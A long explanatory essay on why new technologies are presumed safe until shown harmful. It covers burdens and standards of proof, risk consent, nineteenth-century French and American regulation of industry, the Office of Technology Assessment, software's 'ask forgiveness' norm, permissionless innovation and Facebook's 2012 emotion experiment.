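# Why new technologies are presumed safe until shown harmful, and why the public is rarely asked

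## What it means to presume a technology safe

A presumption of safety is the rule that people may sell or use a new technology until someone shows it is harmful. Most new products reach the public under some form of this rule, usually without anyone asking the people exposed whether they accept the risk.

Harvey Brooks, dean of engineering and applied sciences at Harvard from 1957 to 1975, wrote in *The Burden of Proof* (Chemical and Engineering News) that technology "was considered innocent until proved guilty". Until recently, he wrote, a new product could go ahead if it survived in the market and nobody had convincingly demonstrated harm. He added that the burden was shifting to the innovator, who faced ever higher standards of proof, and that even the makers of automobiles, pesticides and detergents were having to defend products they had sold for years.

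In *Technology and Values*, a talk from the summer of 1972, Brooks explained why presuming technologies safe may once have been reasonable. A profitable product had visible benefits, while its harms were scattered and sporadic. Industry as a whole was also small compared with the natural cycles that absorbed its waste. By 1972 industry had grown too large for that to hold, and chemists could measure traces that their predecessors would have missed.

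### Four questions inside one phrase

"Innocent until proved guilty" combines four decisions that a legislature can make separately: who must produce the evidence (the burden of proof), how strong it must be (the standard of proof), what happens while it is missing, and who pays if harm follows. The burden of proof also determines who loses if the evidence stays inconclusive.

Take a laundry detergent with a new enzyme in it, which some buyers suspect of giving them rashes.

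| Question | Answer under a presumption of safety | A change to this answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Who must produce the evidence? | The buyer with the rash, her doctor, or a public agency | The maker must run skin tests, and goes on selling while they run |
| How strong must it be? | A convincing demonstration of harm | The agency may act once harm is more likely than not, but still has to find the evidence itself |
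| What happens while it is missing? | The detergent stays on the shelf | Shops stop selling it during the inquiry, and the agency must still prove harm to make the ban permanent |
| Who pays if harm follows? | The presumption leaves this open; suppose the buyer pays | The maker pays for every rash the enzyme causes, and can still launch without a single test |

Someone who calls for "more proof of safety" could mean several of these things. For example, *Taking action on developmental toxicity*, which deals with chemicals that harm children's development, proposes that society judge toxins by a preponderance of evidence ("more likely than not") instead of proof beyond reasonable doubt. That would let regulators act sooner, but it would not by itself require manufacturers to run any experiments.

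The answers are separable in principle, but they affect each other in practice. If sales continue while the evidence is missing, the maker has little to gain by looking for it. Brooks (1970) made a related complaint in *The Assessment of Technology* that the people who decide on a technology often have little incentive, responsibility or authority to consider its undesirable consequences. If the detergent can't be sold until the evidence is in, however, the maker will want the tests finished quickly, regardless of who has the legal burden of proof.

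When evidence is nearly impossible to get, whoever has the burden of proof will lose. In the 1972 talk, Brooks borrowed an example from the physicist Alvin Weinberg. The radiation exposure limit for the general population had until recently been 150 millirems. If damage rises in proportion to dose, that amount should raise genetic defects in mice by half a percent, and testing that prediction would take nearly ten billion mice. Brooks also discussed the American supersonic airliner, whose opponents had forecast about ten thousand extra skin cancers worldwide, on the theory that exhaust would thin the ozone layer. He argued that if nobody had thought of the theory, five hundred of the aircraft could have flown for years and the effect would have been virtually impossible to find in the cancer statistics.

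The standard of proof determines which mistakes people make. They can treat a harmful technology as safe (a false negative) or a safe one as harmful (a false positive). A laboratory test with only a one-in-twenty chance of flagging a harmless chemical can still have an even chance of missing a serious effect. A regulator who insists on few false positives, and never asks how often the test misses harm, unknowingly favors treating technologies as safe.

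### Approval, liability and consent

Prior approval requires an authority to find a product or activity acceptable before anyone uses it. European law applies this rule to drugs, pesticides and food additives. *Doxastic Precautionary Principle as Political Encroachment* says that the business that wants to sell then has to supply the science. Where no such procedure exists, private individuals, consumer associations or public authorities may have to show the risk.

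After-the-fact liability lets an activity go ahead and makes whoever carries it out pay for any harm it causes. Many countries combine it with prior approval for medicines. On its own, liability works best when an injured person can identify the cause, as a driver whose brakes failed often can. One of Brooks's ten thousand skin-cancer patients could not have done so, and the airline would never have had to pay.

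Two broader policy views are associated with these devices. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require protective action before anyone has proven harm. Its strong versions put the burden of proof on the innovator. Permissionless innovation is the opposing view that the law should allow experiments by default and deal with problems as they appear.

Presuming a technology safe does not involve asking anyone. Risk imposition means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. A factory that vents a possibly harmful gas for thirty years and injures no one has still imposed a risk on the town. Informed consent is agreement by a person who understands the risk and is free to refuse it. Collective consent is agreement on behalf of a whole group, reached through a vote, a representative body or a citizens' panel, and it binds those who disagreed.

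A patient who joins a drug trial gives nearly textbook informed consent. Someone explains what the drug might do to her, she signs a form, and she can leave if she objects. When a new factory opens on a street, a resident may face a smaller or larger risk than the patient does, but he signs nothing and can refuse only by moving. If the town council granted the factory a permit, he has at most taken part in collective consent, and he may have voted for a candidate who lost.

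Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, draws the same contrast with self-driving cars in TDWI's *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*. The buyer signs forms, which mostly protect the company, but a pedestrian the car may hit signs none. Green concedes that sending a detailed form to everyone in the United States would be hopeless, and looks to elected officials to stand in for the public. Whether officials can give morally valid consent on other people's behalf is a hard question in ethics.

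The distinction between chosen and unchosen risk is also less clear than the examples of the patient and the resident suggest. Brooks observed that people demand far more protection for someone who buys a house beside a nuclear plant or an airport than for someone who drives a car, because driving is supposed to be voluntary. Yet in most of the United States people need a car to earn a living. He thought the decision to drive was probably less voluntary than the decision to buy near an airport, especially one that was already there. That qualification matters in the factory example because the resident at number 12 lived there before the factory arrived.

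### How far the courtroom comparison goes

The comparison with criminal law fits in one important respect, which is that a court trying a defendant and a society assessing a new chemical both have to decide even when the evidence is poor, so both need a rule for who loses in that case. Criminal courts strongly favour acquittal because they count a wrongful conviction as several times worse than a wrongful release. The law also separates several ideas that the slogan combines. *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case With and Without Probabilities*, a study of how to reason about the evidence in a criminal case, distinguishes the burden of proof from the standard of proof, and both from the presumption of innocence and the defendant's right to silence.

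The comparison between a product and a criminal defendant is limited, because a product has no rights. The presumption of innocence protects a person from punishment for something she did not do, and a product cannot be punished. Restricting a detergent does affect the seller's freedom to trade and the buyers' interest in clean shirts. Those interests matter, but people ordinarily trade such interests against others, which they mostly do not do with liberty from wrongful imprisonment. The right to silence is even harder to apply to products, since the manufacturer often knows more about the product than anyone else does.

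The larger difference is timing. A criminal trial usually looks back at a finished act, whereas people continue to be exposed to a product while its safety is still in question. Environmental Law Reporter's *1974 Developments Underscore Need for Altered Standard of Proof in Public Health Cases* describes such a case in Duluth, Minnesota. The Reserve Mining company was discharging waste into Lake Superior, and an appeals court held that judges had to take the company's economic hardship into account. The Supreme Court let that ruling stand, and the discharge continued. Schools around Duluth installed filters to remove fibres from the drinking water, and the Environmental Protection Agency banned aircraft and buses from filling their water tanks in the city. Early in 1971, the agency had also begun proceedings to remove the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin from use, and in 1974 those proceedings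 still depended on the standard of proof.

Criminal law presumes innocence, but it also has police to look for evidence of guilt. Brooks said of technology that "the burden of proof was on the prosecutor", but he reported in the same passage that hardly anyone had searched systematically for harmful effects, and that most discoveries came by accident or as a by-product of basic research. If no one has the job of looking for harm, the public learns very little from the absence of proof. People nonetheless infer "it is harmless" from "nobody has proved it harmful", which *Taking action on developmental toxicity* identifies as the fallacy of the appeal to ignorance.

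*A comparative study on the governance approaches for biotechnological risks* traces the burden of proof to the general rule that each party proves the claims it makes, which the International Court of Justice applies to states. This rule doesn't settle who carries the burden, because "this detergent is safe" is as much a claim as "this detergent causes rashes". *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (2008) argues that everybody owes reasons in ordinary reasoned discussion, and that one-sided burdens are exceptions typically found in law and formal debate. Philosophers have proposed many exceptions, and *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* mentions the presumption of innocence, atheism, the existence of a material world and the claim that a building site is safe to visit, though most visitors would not want the foreman to presume this.

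So the burden of proof has to be justified by its results. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* takes this view, treating burden rules as only a means to other goals, such as avoiding one kind of error more than another. In *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, the economist Louis Kaplow models the choice as a trade-off in which deterring more harmful acts also discourages more harmless ones.

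A court can also resolve doubt in favor of the party challenging a technology. The Philippine Supreme Court has done so for environmental cases, under a rule that *Agricultural biotechnology in the courts* reproduces. When science cannot fully establish that an activity causes an environmental effect, judges must give "the benefit of the doubt" to the people's constitutional right to a balanced and healthful ecology.

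### Guilty until proven innocent

David Brower, the American conservationist who founded Friends of the Earth, wanted to reverse the presumption of safety for all technologies. A collection of his sayings from the Emily Fund includes the line "All technology should be assumed guilty until proven innocent." His reason was probably that some losses are permanent. In *David Brower Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, he advises against getting rid of anything you can't replace, and gives species as his example.

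Brower's sentence shifts the burden of proof to the maker and keeps the product off the market in the meantime, but it leaves the standard of proof undefined. If "proven" means beyond reasonable doubt, the maker now faces the problem of the ten billion mice, because a maker can no more show that a tiny effect is absent than a critic can show that it is present. Hudson Institute's *Technological Innovation* makes this objection, arguing that full and definitive studies of complex projects are often not feasible and that high standards of justification, if enforced across the board, would stop many important projects from starting. The objection is sound against Brower's wording, but it has much less force against a rule that requires the maker to show that a product is safe enough, using tests that a competent laboratory can finish.

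*Debating the Precautionary Principle* (van den Belt, 2003), an editorial on genetically modified crops, includes both slogans in its full title. It opens with an experiment that Cornell University researchers published in 1999, in which monarch butterfly caterpillars that ate leaves dusted with pollen from a modified maize grew more slowly and died more often. Even if they agreed on the evidence, someone who follows Brooks's old rule would study real fields while farmers went on planting, whereas a follower of Brower would stop the planting.

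History, philosophy and decision theory can all help settle which of them is right. The historical record can show whether anyone chose the presumption of safety or it arose for lack of an alternative, though a rule nobody chose may still be a good one. Philosophers can say what sort of agreement, if any, would make it fair to impose a risk on the resident at number 12. Decision theorists can work out who should bear the burden of proof once somebody has decided how bad each kind of error is, but people usually disagree about that.

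Researchers can partly observe what the public wants. They can study revealed preference, which they infer from what people do and put up with, or expressed preference, which is what people say when asked. Revealed preference can mislead when people have little choice, as with Brooks's commuter, who drives because he has to. Surveys can mislead because respondents give up nothing by answering. Local votes and citizens' panels come closer to a real choice, and they can show whether communities refuse everything when asked.

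Case histories can show how often early warnings proved right, provided the historian counts false alarms as well as famous disasters. Laws that have already reversed the burden of proof allow a more direct test, because researchers can compare the numbers of products and injuries before and after the change. For frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, the evidence includes what developers must show before release. The most demanding form is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case can show who supplies the evidence and who judges it, but not that the people exposed to the system have consented.

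## The historical record: how the presumption arose

According to a common account, people in the age of coal and steam trusted technology and recognized its risks only after 1945, when nuclear power and pesticides frightened them. The best-known version is *Risk Society* (1986), by the German sociologist Ulrich Beck. Beck argued that older hazards were local, easy to notice and insurable, while the new ones are global, hard to detect without scientific instruments and too large for any insurer. If Beck is right, nobody in the nineteenth century really chose to presume technologies safe, since few people saw a danger to argue about.

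The French historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz found constant argument in the records of the period. In *Beck Back in the 19th Century* (2007), he describes farmers who sued chemical works, doctors who wanted vaccination halted until they could study it longer, and Parisians who thought a gas tank might destroy their city. France's control of noxious trades is the most useful case, because the state replaced a system that was already fairly cautious.

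### From the police to the prefect

In the eighteenth century, French doctors thought that air, water and surroundings largely determined health, so they saw foul-smelling workshops as a cause of disease. The police were responsible for keeping the air wholesome, as well as for street cleaning and food inspection. In Paris, forty-eight commissioners watched over twenty districts. The police could fine offenders or order a workshop destroyed, and they drove tanners, starch-makers, glue-makers and tripe-dressers out of the cities as residents complained. Officials could also hold an inquiry *de commodo et incommodo*, in which they asked the neighbours about the advantages and drawbacks of a works before it opened.

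This fell short of asking for consent. Results depended on the relative strength of the guilds, the police and the residents, and a tannery that left Paris caused the same smell elsewhere. Still, a complaint could close a workshop, and its owner had no guarantee that he could stay.

The French Revolution abolished the guilds and the old courts, and war created an urgent need for chemicals and gunpowder. The monarchy had kept powder works several kilometres from houses. In 1793 the revolutionary government concentrated arms production in Paris, and the following year the powder works at Grenelle exploded, causing more than a thousand casualties. France had about a dozen sulphuric acid works in 1789, and more than forty others opened under the Revolution and Napoleon. Dozens of artificial soda factories opened around 1809, releasing a tonne of hydrochloric acid vapour for every two tonnes of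 soda they made.

Jean-Antoine Chaptal, a former interior minister, was also one of France's largest chemical manufacturers. One of his plants near Marseille had 1.2 million francs of fixed capital. In 1804 he and a fellow chemist, Guyton de Morveau, complained that nobody could sensibly invest in such a business while a mere police magistrate could ruin it.

The decree of 15 October 1810 gave manufacturers the security they wanted. It sorted works into three classes. The worst, including soda works, had to be away from homes and needed the central government's approval, after an inquiry in every commune within five kilometres. Works in the second class could be near houses if the prefect, the government's chief officer in each department, approved them after an inquiry. A sub-prefect decided on the mildest after asking the mayor's opinion.

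This prior approval mainly protected the factory, although requiring it sounds like the opposite of presuming safety. Once a factory was authorised, neighbours had little hope of closing it, and the decree sent their claims for damage to the civil courts. A farmer whose vines died could get money there, but the fumes would continue. The new Penal Code of the same year punished people who gave off unhealthy vapours in front of their buildings, but the decree in effect exempted the big polluters.

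Geneviève Massard-Guilbaud, whose history of French industrial pollution is the subject of La Vie des idées' *Free Markets Free Polluters*, also sees the decree as a way to shield manufacturers from their neighbours. She adds that townspeople learned to use its inquiries to protect themselves, which the government had not intended. But enforcement was poor. Manufacturers mostly ignored the prefects' decisions, and France had no dedicated inspectors until 1917.

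Compensation did sometimes reduce pollution. Around Marseille, acid from the soda works damaged vines and olive trees for miles. In 1816 the prefect jailed the leaders of the protests and sent gendarmes to guard the factories, so the farmers went to court. By the 1820s, Fressoz reports, suits against chemical manufacturers made up about a tenth of civil cases in the Marseille and Aix courts. Lawyers advanced the fees to small farmers in return for a share of the damages. In 1826 the royal court at Aix accepted that owners had suffered moral damage as well as lost crops, and a major landowner could then receive up to 80,000 francs.

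Manufacturers protested that the courts were undoing the government's authorisations. The interior ministry's advisers replied that heavy damages would force manufacturers to find a way to condense the vapours, and at Septèmes a manufacturer named Rougier found one. He trapped the acid by running the fumes through half-mile tunnels in the chalk hills. But the acid ate away the tunnels, so he had to rebuild them every two years. The scheme lasted only while the community was ready to sue, and soda works elsewhere polluted as before. In the 1850s a gas company in Marseille found it easier to pay for the wells it polluted than to seal its tar tanks.

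Brooks suggested that it was once reasonable to presume technologies safe because industry was small and its harms were scattered. But around Marseille, the harm was obvious and concentrated near the factories, and the government still kept them open.

### Vaccination, gas and "disinhibition"

Smallpox vaccination, which began in France in 1800, raised a harder problem than the visible damage that neighbours of a soda works objected to, because any harm might not appear for decades. The physician Marcus Herz said that even 100,000 trials could not settle the matter, because the worry was about long-term effects and vaccinators had only two years' experience. He wanted them to stop, observe the people already vaccinated for eight or ten years, publish the results, and then perhaps vaccinate another 100,000. Under his plan, everyone else would wait until a generation had passed without ill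 effects.

Herz's plan would have been a terrible mistake, because vaccination turned out to be a great success and smallpox would have gone on killing children in the meantime. Other critics had a better point. A doctor named Vaumes warned that impure vaccine could transmit syphilis, which later happened in some arm-to-arm vaccinations. When critics accused the official vaccine committee of hiding contaminations, he proposed that an independent jury of honest men assess the facts. He wanted to exclude doctors because they were already too involved.

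A similar dispute arose in Paris in the 1820s over a gasometer, a tank that stored gas for lighting. At 200,000 cubic feet, it was ten times the size of the largest in London. Opponents said that one malfunction could kill 600,000 people, and pointed out that insurers would not cover the tank or the houses around it. Members of the Academy of Sciences, some of whom had money in gas, conceded that an explosion would be disastrous for the neighbourhood but called it practically impossible. The government let the tank stand and imposed strict technical requirements.

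This dispute is awkward for Beck because it concerned an uninsurable risk with a tiny probability and enormous consequences, which he regards as a new kind of risk. The tank's opponents surely exaggerated the death toll, but its supporters could not test their reassurances. The English chemist Humphry Davy told a parliamentary inquiry in 1823 that small experiments could not give perfect confidence about apparatus 100,000 times larger. Gas companies learned how their networks behaved by running them, and in the 1840s about a quarter of the gas in Paris leaked away.

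In *Modernity and the Climate Crisis*, an excerpt from his book *Happy Apocalypse*, Fressoz calls the process "disinhibition". People first consider a danger and then normalise it, with the help of anything that makes the technology acceptable, such as safety standards, official inquiries, reassuring theories and deliberately produced ignorance. He argues that measures said to contain risks generally ended up legitimising what industry had already done.

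The Paris health council, a body of about a dozen experts founded in 1802, collected evidence in industry's favour, so manufacturers did not have to rely on the absence of proof of harm. Two of its members, Parent-Duchâtelet and Darcet, wrote in 1829 that showing a factory to be harmless took more facts than showing its drawbacks, and that gathering those facts was a great service to manufacturers. Paris hospitals regularly warned about white lead, a pigment, but according to La Vie des idées, the council's doctors avoided the question of danger and stressed the need to protect French industry.

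Officials sometimes regulated without waiting for injuries. *The emergence of the technical safety standard in France, c. 1820* recounts that in 1823 the government required steam engines and gasometers to follow a design set by the Academy of Sciences, although neither had yet caused an accident in France. It wanted to limit the danger, legalise it, and win over nervous city property owners. Gralla, in *Book Review*, quotes Fressoz as writing that discussion of a technology begins only after the first complaints or accidents, when the technology is already established. The 1823 rules only partly fit this account, since they came before any French accident. Fressoz's earlier article also argues that opposition was crucial in making technologies safer. Both claims can be true, because a rule can make a gasometer safer and also end the argument about whether to have one.

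When accidents happened, the burden of proof could decide the outcome. France's first railway disaster occurred in May 1842, when a locomotive axle broke on the line between Paris and Versailles. The prosecutor charged the company and its officers with manslaughter. The axle was new and made of good iron, and expert witnesses contradicted one another about why it had failed. Because nobody could establish the cause, the court acquitted the defendants and the victims got no compensation.

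### Huzar's planetary council

Eugène Huzar, an obscure lawyer, developed a general theory from these quarrels in *La Fin du monde par la science* ("The End of the World through Science", 1855) and its 1857 sequel. He denied being an enemy of progress. He argued that scientists learn by experiment, and so find out what an action does only after taking it. He predicted that their mistakes would grow as technologies became more powerful, until one was too large to survive.

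Huzar wanted scientists to prove that canals, mines, deforestation and other innovations were perfectly harmless before anyone went ahead. He also proposed a world council, the *édilité planétaire*, to authorise important experiments and decide whether a nation might clear its forests, extract coal or cut through an isthmus. Citizens would choose its members from the scientific elite, and a telegraph network would keep it informed of everything important. But Huzar thought the council could only delay the catastrophe, because it would depend on the same experimental science.

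His list of dangers shows the problem with his standard of proof. He predicted that within a century or two, billions of tons of carbon dioxide from coal might trouble "the world's harmony". He also wondered whether removing so much coal would tilt the Earth's axis. In 1855 nobody could have proved either effect impossible, so a council that demanded such proof would have had to stop coal mining because of the unfounded worry about the axis as well as the sound one about carbon dioxide.

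The book appeared in April 1855, a few weeks before the Universal Exhibition opened in Paris, where five million visitors came to admire the machines. Every major periodical reviewed the book, mostly with praise, and it had gone through three editions by 1865. Anxiety about technology clearly had an audience, but enthusiasm did too, and the exhibition's attendance gives no reason to think the worriers were a majority.

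### Did American courts make room for industry?

In the United States, judges had much of the power that the French decree gave to prefects. James Willard Hurst, in *Law and the Conditions of Freedom in the Nineteenth-Century United States* (1956), argued that Americans used law to release private energy for economic growth. Morton Horwitz was more critical in *The Transformation of American Law* (1977), arguing that between 1780 and 1860 judges rewrote common-law rules that had protected landowners from interference, and that injured neighbours and workers thereby subsidised industry.

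*Losee v. Buchanan*, which New York's highest court decided in 1873, came after the period Horwitz covered but illustrates his point. A paper company's steam boiler exploded and flew onto a neighbour's land, damaging his buildings. The court held that the neighbour could recover nothing from the owners unless someone had been careless. "We must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads," the judge wrote, reasoning that the general benefits of civilisation compensate people for putting up with the risk. A few years earlier, in *Rylands v. Fletcher*, the English courts had made a mill owner pay for the damage from a burst reservoir without proof that he had been careless himself.

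The main objection came from Gary Schwartz, in *Tort Law and the Economy in Nineteenth-Century America* (1981). Schwartz read the appeal decisions on accidental injury from New Hampshire and California and found that judges were often hard on railways and generous to victims. He also disputed that earlier law had generally made people pay for harm they caused without fault. If he was right, the courts had less of a strict rule to relax. His evidence weakens the claim that judges as a group set out to help industry, but it covers only two states, and appeal records leave out everyone who could not afford to sue. In *Losee*, at least, one important court weighed the neighbour's loss against industrial progress and knowingly left him to bear it.

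### The 1969 report and the Office of Technology Assessment

In the 1960s Emilio Daddario, a congressman from Connecticut, asked the National Academy of Sciences to study how the country might judge technologies before committing to them. Harvey Brooks chaired the panel, and Congress received its report, *Technology* (1969), that July. It was the first official challenge to the presumption of safety as a general rule.

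The Academy's panel wrote that the burden of uncertainty had historically fallen on people who challenged a technological trend. Its examples included oil drilling off Santa Barbara, the routine release of chemicals, and a supersonic airliner whose developers kept postponing research on the sonic boom. The panel blamed this on the lack of any group whose job was to make the best case against a technology before too many people depended on it. It listed how to divide "the burdens of uncertainty" between "the innovator and his opponents" as one of the unsolved problems.

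The panel did not want to make every innovator prove that a technology was harmless. It accepted that Congress had been right to demand advance assurances for some technologies, such as drugs and nuclear reactors, but argued that a general requirement would favour whatever already existed, leave useful inventions unused and presuppose an objective measure of social benefit that nobody had. It also said that opponents of change are sometimes too powerful, as when building interests resist cheaper construction methods and the people who need cheaper housing have no lobby.

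The panel proposed a body that would study technologies and advise on them. In *Approaches and Recommendations*, the report's fifth chapter, it insisted that this body have no power to approve or block any technology, arguing that political pressure would corrupt an agency with that power. It also wanted citizens' groups to be heard and surrogate representatives to speak for people too scattered to organise, but it did not ask for the public's consent to be required.

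The report is better as an argument than as history. The panel began with case studies but dropped them because it could not find a manageable set that represented so many technologies. It used the material it had gathered only as background, so the report gives brief examples instead of full histories.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment through the Technology Assessment Act of 1972. The office sent Congress its annual report under the same law (Office of Technology Assessment, 1976). Daddario became its first director. The office produced some 750 studies, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. Critics complained that its work arrived too late to help with votes, and its doubts about President Reagan's missile shield had angered some conservatives. After Republicans won both houses in 1994 and promised to cut spending, Congress ended the office's funding, and it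 closed in September 1995. Congress lost a source of advice, but the burden of proof did not shift, because the office had never had authority over any product.

### Sleepwalking, irresponsibility or choice

In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), the American political theorist Langdon Winner argued that the public was not asked about new technologies because hardly anyone noticed there was anything to decide. He called this "technological somnambulism", or sleepwalking. In his view, people think of technologies as tools they can pick up and put down, so they pay little attention to how those tools change their work, towns and habits.

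Beck developed his explanation, "organised irresponsibility", after *Risk Society*. Courts and regulators look for a particular culprit and demand proof that his act caused a particular injury. When thousands of factories and vehicles contribute to one harm, nobody can supply that proof, so no one is held responsible even though every institution has followed its rules.

Fressoz rejects both the idea that people took on these risks unknowingly and Beck's chronology. "Risks are chosen knowingly," he told Cambise, François-Mansuy and colleagues in *Beyond “Transitionism”*, an interview of April 2026. He said that Beck had built an interesting theory on "a false history", and that the claim that people became aware of the risks only recently is useful to polluters because it excuses what was done in the past.

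The French archives support Fressoz on the main point. Chaptal, the prefects and the Academy knew that people feared the acid works and the gasometer, because those people sent petitions, published pamphlets and went to court. Some asked for the public to have a say. The chemist Clément-Désormes argued during the gas controversy that only open debate among many kinds of people could produce a sound decision about an invention.

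The word "knowingly" needs qualifying, because officials knew that a danger was in dispute but not how large it was. Some of the people exposed also had not chosen the risk. The owners of the soda works chose to run them and the government chose to protect them, but the farmers downwind plainly refused to accept the risk. White lead manufacturers hired ex-convicts, who had little choice and whose illnesses were easier to blame on something else.

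Beck's mechanism holds up better than his dates. The 1842 railway trial is a small example: the company escaped blame because no expert could say which cause had broken the axle. Winner is most convincing about effects that grow with scale. The 1969 panel noted that the United States had four motor cars in 1895 and about 80 million in 1968. It was easy to predict that a petrol engine would give off fumes, but much harder to foresee that cars would become the main source of air pollution in cities.

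British history supports part of the French account. Manufacturers there also hoped the courts would free them from restrictions on where they could build, but English nuisance law continued to protect landowners. In *St Helen's Smelting Co v Tipping* (1865), the House of Lords upheld damages for a landowner whose trees a copper smelter had harmed, but held that people in industrial districts had to tolerate more discomfort. The Alkali Act of 1863 had already required soda works to condense at least 95 per cent of their hydrochloric acid. Britain had the same early complaints as France but no single decision like the decree of 1810, and its law protected estate owners much more than families in factory towns.

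Evidence from two countries cannot represent the whole world. La Vie des idées points out that a purely French history can miss pollution that moved abroad, including to the colonies, where residents had even less say. The archives also contain more about technologies that smelled, exploded or killed crops, because people wrote to the prefect to complain about them. Asbestos did none of these things as it spread into houses and cars, so the people who breathed it had no reason to complain until some of them fell ill.

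## Asking forgiveness rather than permission: the norm in software

Software developers often defend acting without approval by saying that it is easier to ask forgiveness than permission. They usually credit Grace Hopper, the mathematician and US Navy rear admiral who built one of the first compilers (programs that translate human-readable code into machine instructions). Computer scientists remember the saying as her motto, for example in *Remembering Grace Hopper* in Communications of the ACM. It fits a presumption of safety, under which a company that waits for approval only gives its competitors a head start.

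### What Hopper meant

Hopper popularised the saying but did not invent it. In the online discussion *ask forgiveness get permission*, Garson O'Toole, who researches the origins of quotations, traced the idea to a text of 1846, in which Cardinal Barberini advises the duchess of Modena to conclude a marriage at once because forgiveness would be easier to get afterwards. By 1971 it had appeared in a *Reader's Digest* joke, in which a young soldier uses it as an excuse to a general who has caught him misusing an army vehicle. Shapiro (2014), in the same discussion, said Hopper deserved to be notorious for taking credit for older expressions, including "bug".

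In *It is much easier to apologize than it is to get permission*, Popik found Hopper using the line in December 1982. The following year she said it applied "especially in government". When Voice of America asked her about it in 1985, she explained that "it takes so long in any large organization to get permission". A biographer records a longer version, in which you go ahead once "you've tried it and you know it's going to work".

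Hopper was talking about getting past her own bureaucracy. The superior whose permission she skipped could discipline her if the idea failed, and her advice assumed that she had already tested it. Go Make Things' *Grace Hopper on asking for forgiveness vs. asking for permission* transcribes a talk in which she tells young people to plead that they didn't know they weren't supposed to do it. That excuse may work on a commanding officer, but it is a poor one to give a stranger you have injured.

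Some engineers still use the saying in her sense. Byron, in *radiate intent*, treats it as advice for someone in a large organisation who has a good solution but may not get approval for its costs. He thinks the advice should also include making your intentions plain to colleagues beforehand, so that they have a chance to object.

Python programmers use the saying to describe a way of writing code. For example, a program tries to open a file and handles the error if the file is missing, rather than first checking that it exists. A failed attempt does little harm, and the programmer has already written the code to recover from it.

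The meaning changed when whole companies adopted the attitude. Facebook's engineers worked under the motto "Move fast and break things", and Mark Zuckerberg wrote in his 2012 letter to investors that a company that never breaks anything is probably moving too slowly. When a company doesn't ask permission, it bypasses regulators, customers and bystanders. They can't discipline it the way Hopper's superiors could discipline her, and they may not know that it has done anything.

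### Why it worked for software

A web company can fix a bad line of code on its own servers, and visitors get the repair when they next load the page, whereas a car maker has to recall every car that has a bad brake part. The web company can also release a change to one user in a hundred, watch for trouble and withdraw it the same afternoon. If the worst likely result is a broken button, months of review would cost the company more than the mistake.

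Releasing software first and fixing it later depends on the fix reaching whatever broke. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not receive the fix. Technicians had to repair them by hand while airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

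American policy also favoured going ahead. The Clinton administration's *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* (1997) said that the private sector should lead the internet's development, and that governments should avoid undue restrictions and keep any necessary rules minimal and predictable. A start-up could therefore open an online shop, auction house or message board without a licence specifically for that business.

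Besides regulating websites lightly, Congress had already shielded them from some lawsuits. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. An anonymous AOL user posted advertisements for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number in them. Zeran received death threats and asked AOL to take the advertisements down, but more appeared. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred him from suing AOL, even though he had warned the company.

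Zeran's case complicates the usual defence of acting first, which is that the innovator will answer for any harm later. Companies did not need permission to act, and Section 230 also protected them from much of the liability for harm that followed. The protection does not extend to copyright, an exception that later mattered a great deal to AI developers.

### Thierer's case for permissionless innovation

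Adam Thierer made the fullest argument for this policy in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), written at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. He argues that regulators who plan for the worst case prevent the best case from happening, and that nobody can know what was lost. He also argues that people learn to handle a technology by living with it. When it causes trouble, he would rely on education, social pressure, competition, lawsuits and the ordinary law against fraud and unfair trading.

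The commercial internet is his main example. Until the early 1990s the US government restricted commercial traffic on the network it funded. Once it lifted the restrictions, entrepreneurs built services that no planning agency had foreseen, and American companies came to dominate the market, while few European ones did. This is good evidence that light rules allowed rapid growth, but weaker evidence that they caused America's lead, because American firms also had more venture capital and a huge market with one language. They also built on a network that came out of public research.

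Thierer also points to fears that faded. Portable cameras alarmed people in the late nineteenth century, and society adopted new manners and some new law instead of a ban. When Google launched Gmail in 2004, privacy groups asked it to suspend the service because software scanned messages to choose advertisements. Hundreds of millions of people went on to use it. Gmail users had accepted Google's terms, but Google also scanned messages from their correspondents on other services, who had not.

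His strongest example is probably the driverless car. More than 30,000 people die on American roads each year, mostly after human error, so if automated cars eventually drive better than people, every year of delay means more deaths. A regulator who blocks them will never know who died as a result. Marchant, in *Lessons for New Technologies*, similarly argues that regulators and campaigners hold back biotechnology and nanotechnology products that are at least as safe as those already on sale. He wants governments to reject the precautionary principle, but also to offer voluntary certification of safety tests.

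Thierer accepts prior restraint only where a harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. These conditions exclude harm that is irreversible for one person and catastrophes that are merely possible.

### Facebook's experiment on emotions

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people to find out whether emotions spread between friends online. Software classified posts as positive or negative by the words in them. It hid some of their friends' positive posts from one group of users and some of the negative posts from another. Each time a user viewed their feed, a post of the targeted kind had between a 10 and a 90 per cent chance of being hidden. Facebook hid a similar share of posts at random from control groups. The hidden posts remained on the friends' own pages.

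The effects were tiny. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote, and slightly more negative ones. The researchers counted words and did not measure anyone's mood. A small average also can't rule out a larger effect on a few vulnerable people, and nobody went back to check for one.

The study, published in June 2014, stated that users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy. EPIC, an American privacy group, pointed out that the policy in force during the experiment did not mention research, and that Facebook added the word four months later. *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began* (Vincent, 2014) reported Facebook's reply that its policy had covered the work with or without the word. Under either version of the policy, a user who had read every line would still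 not have known about this experiment or had any way to decline it.

Verma (2014) explained in the journal's *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, did not put the study through its ethics programme because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. The federal rules on human research require consent in most cases, but Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow them. Fiske and Hauser added in *Protecting human research participants in the age of big data* that commercial experiments are everywhere online, and that the only protection for the people in them is agreements they typically don't read.

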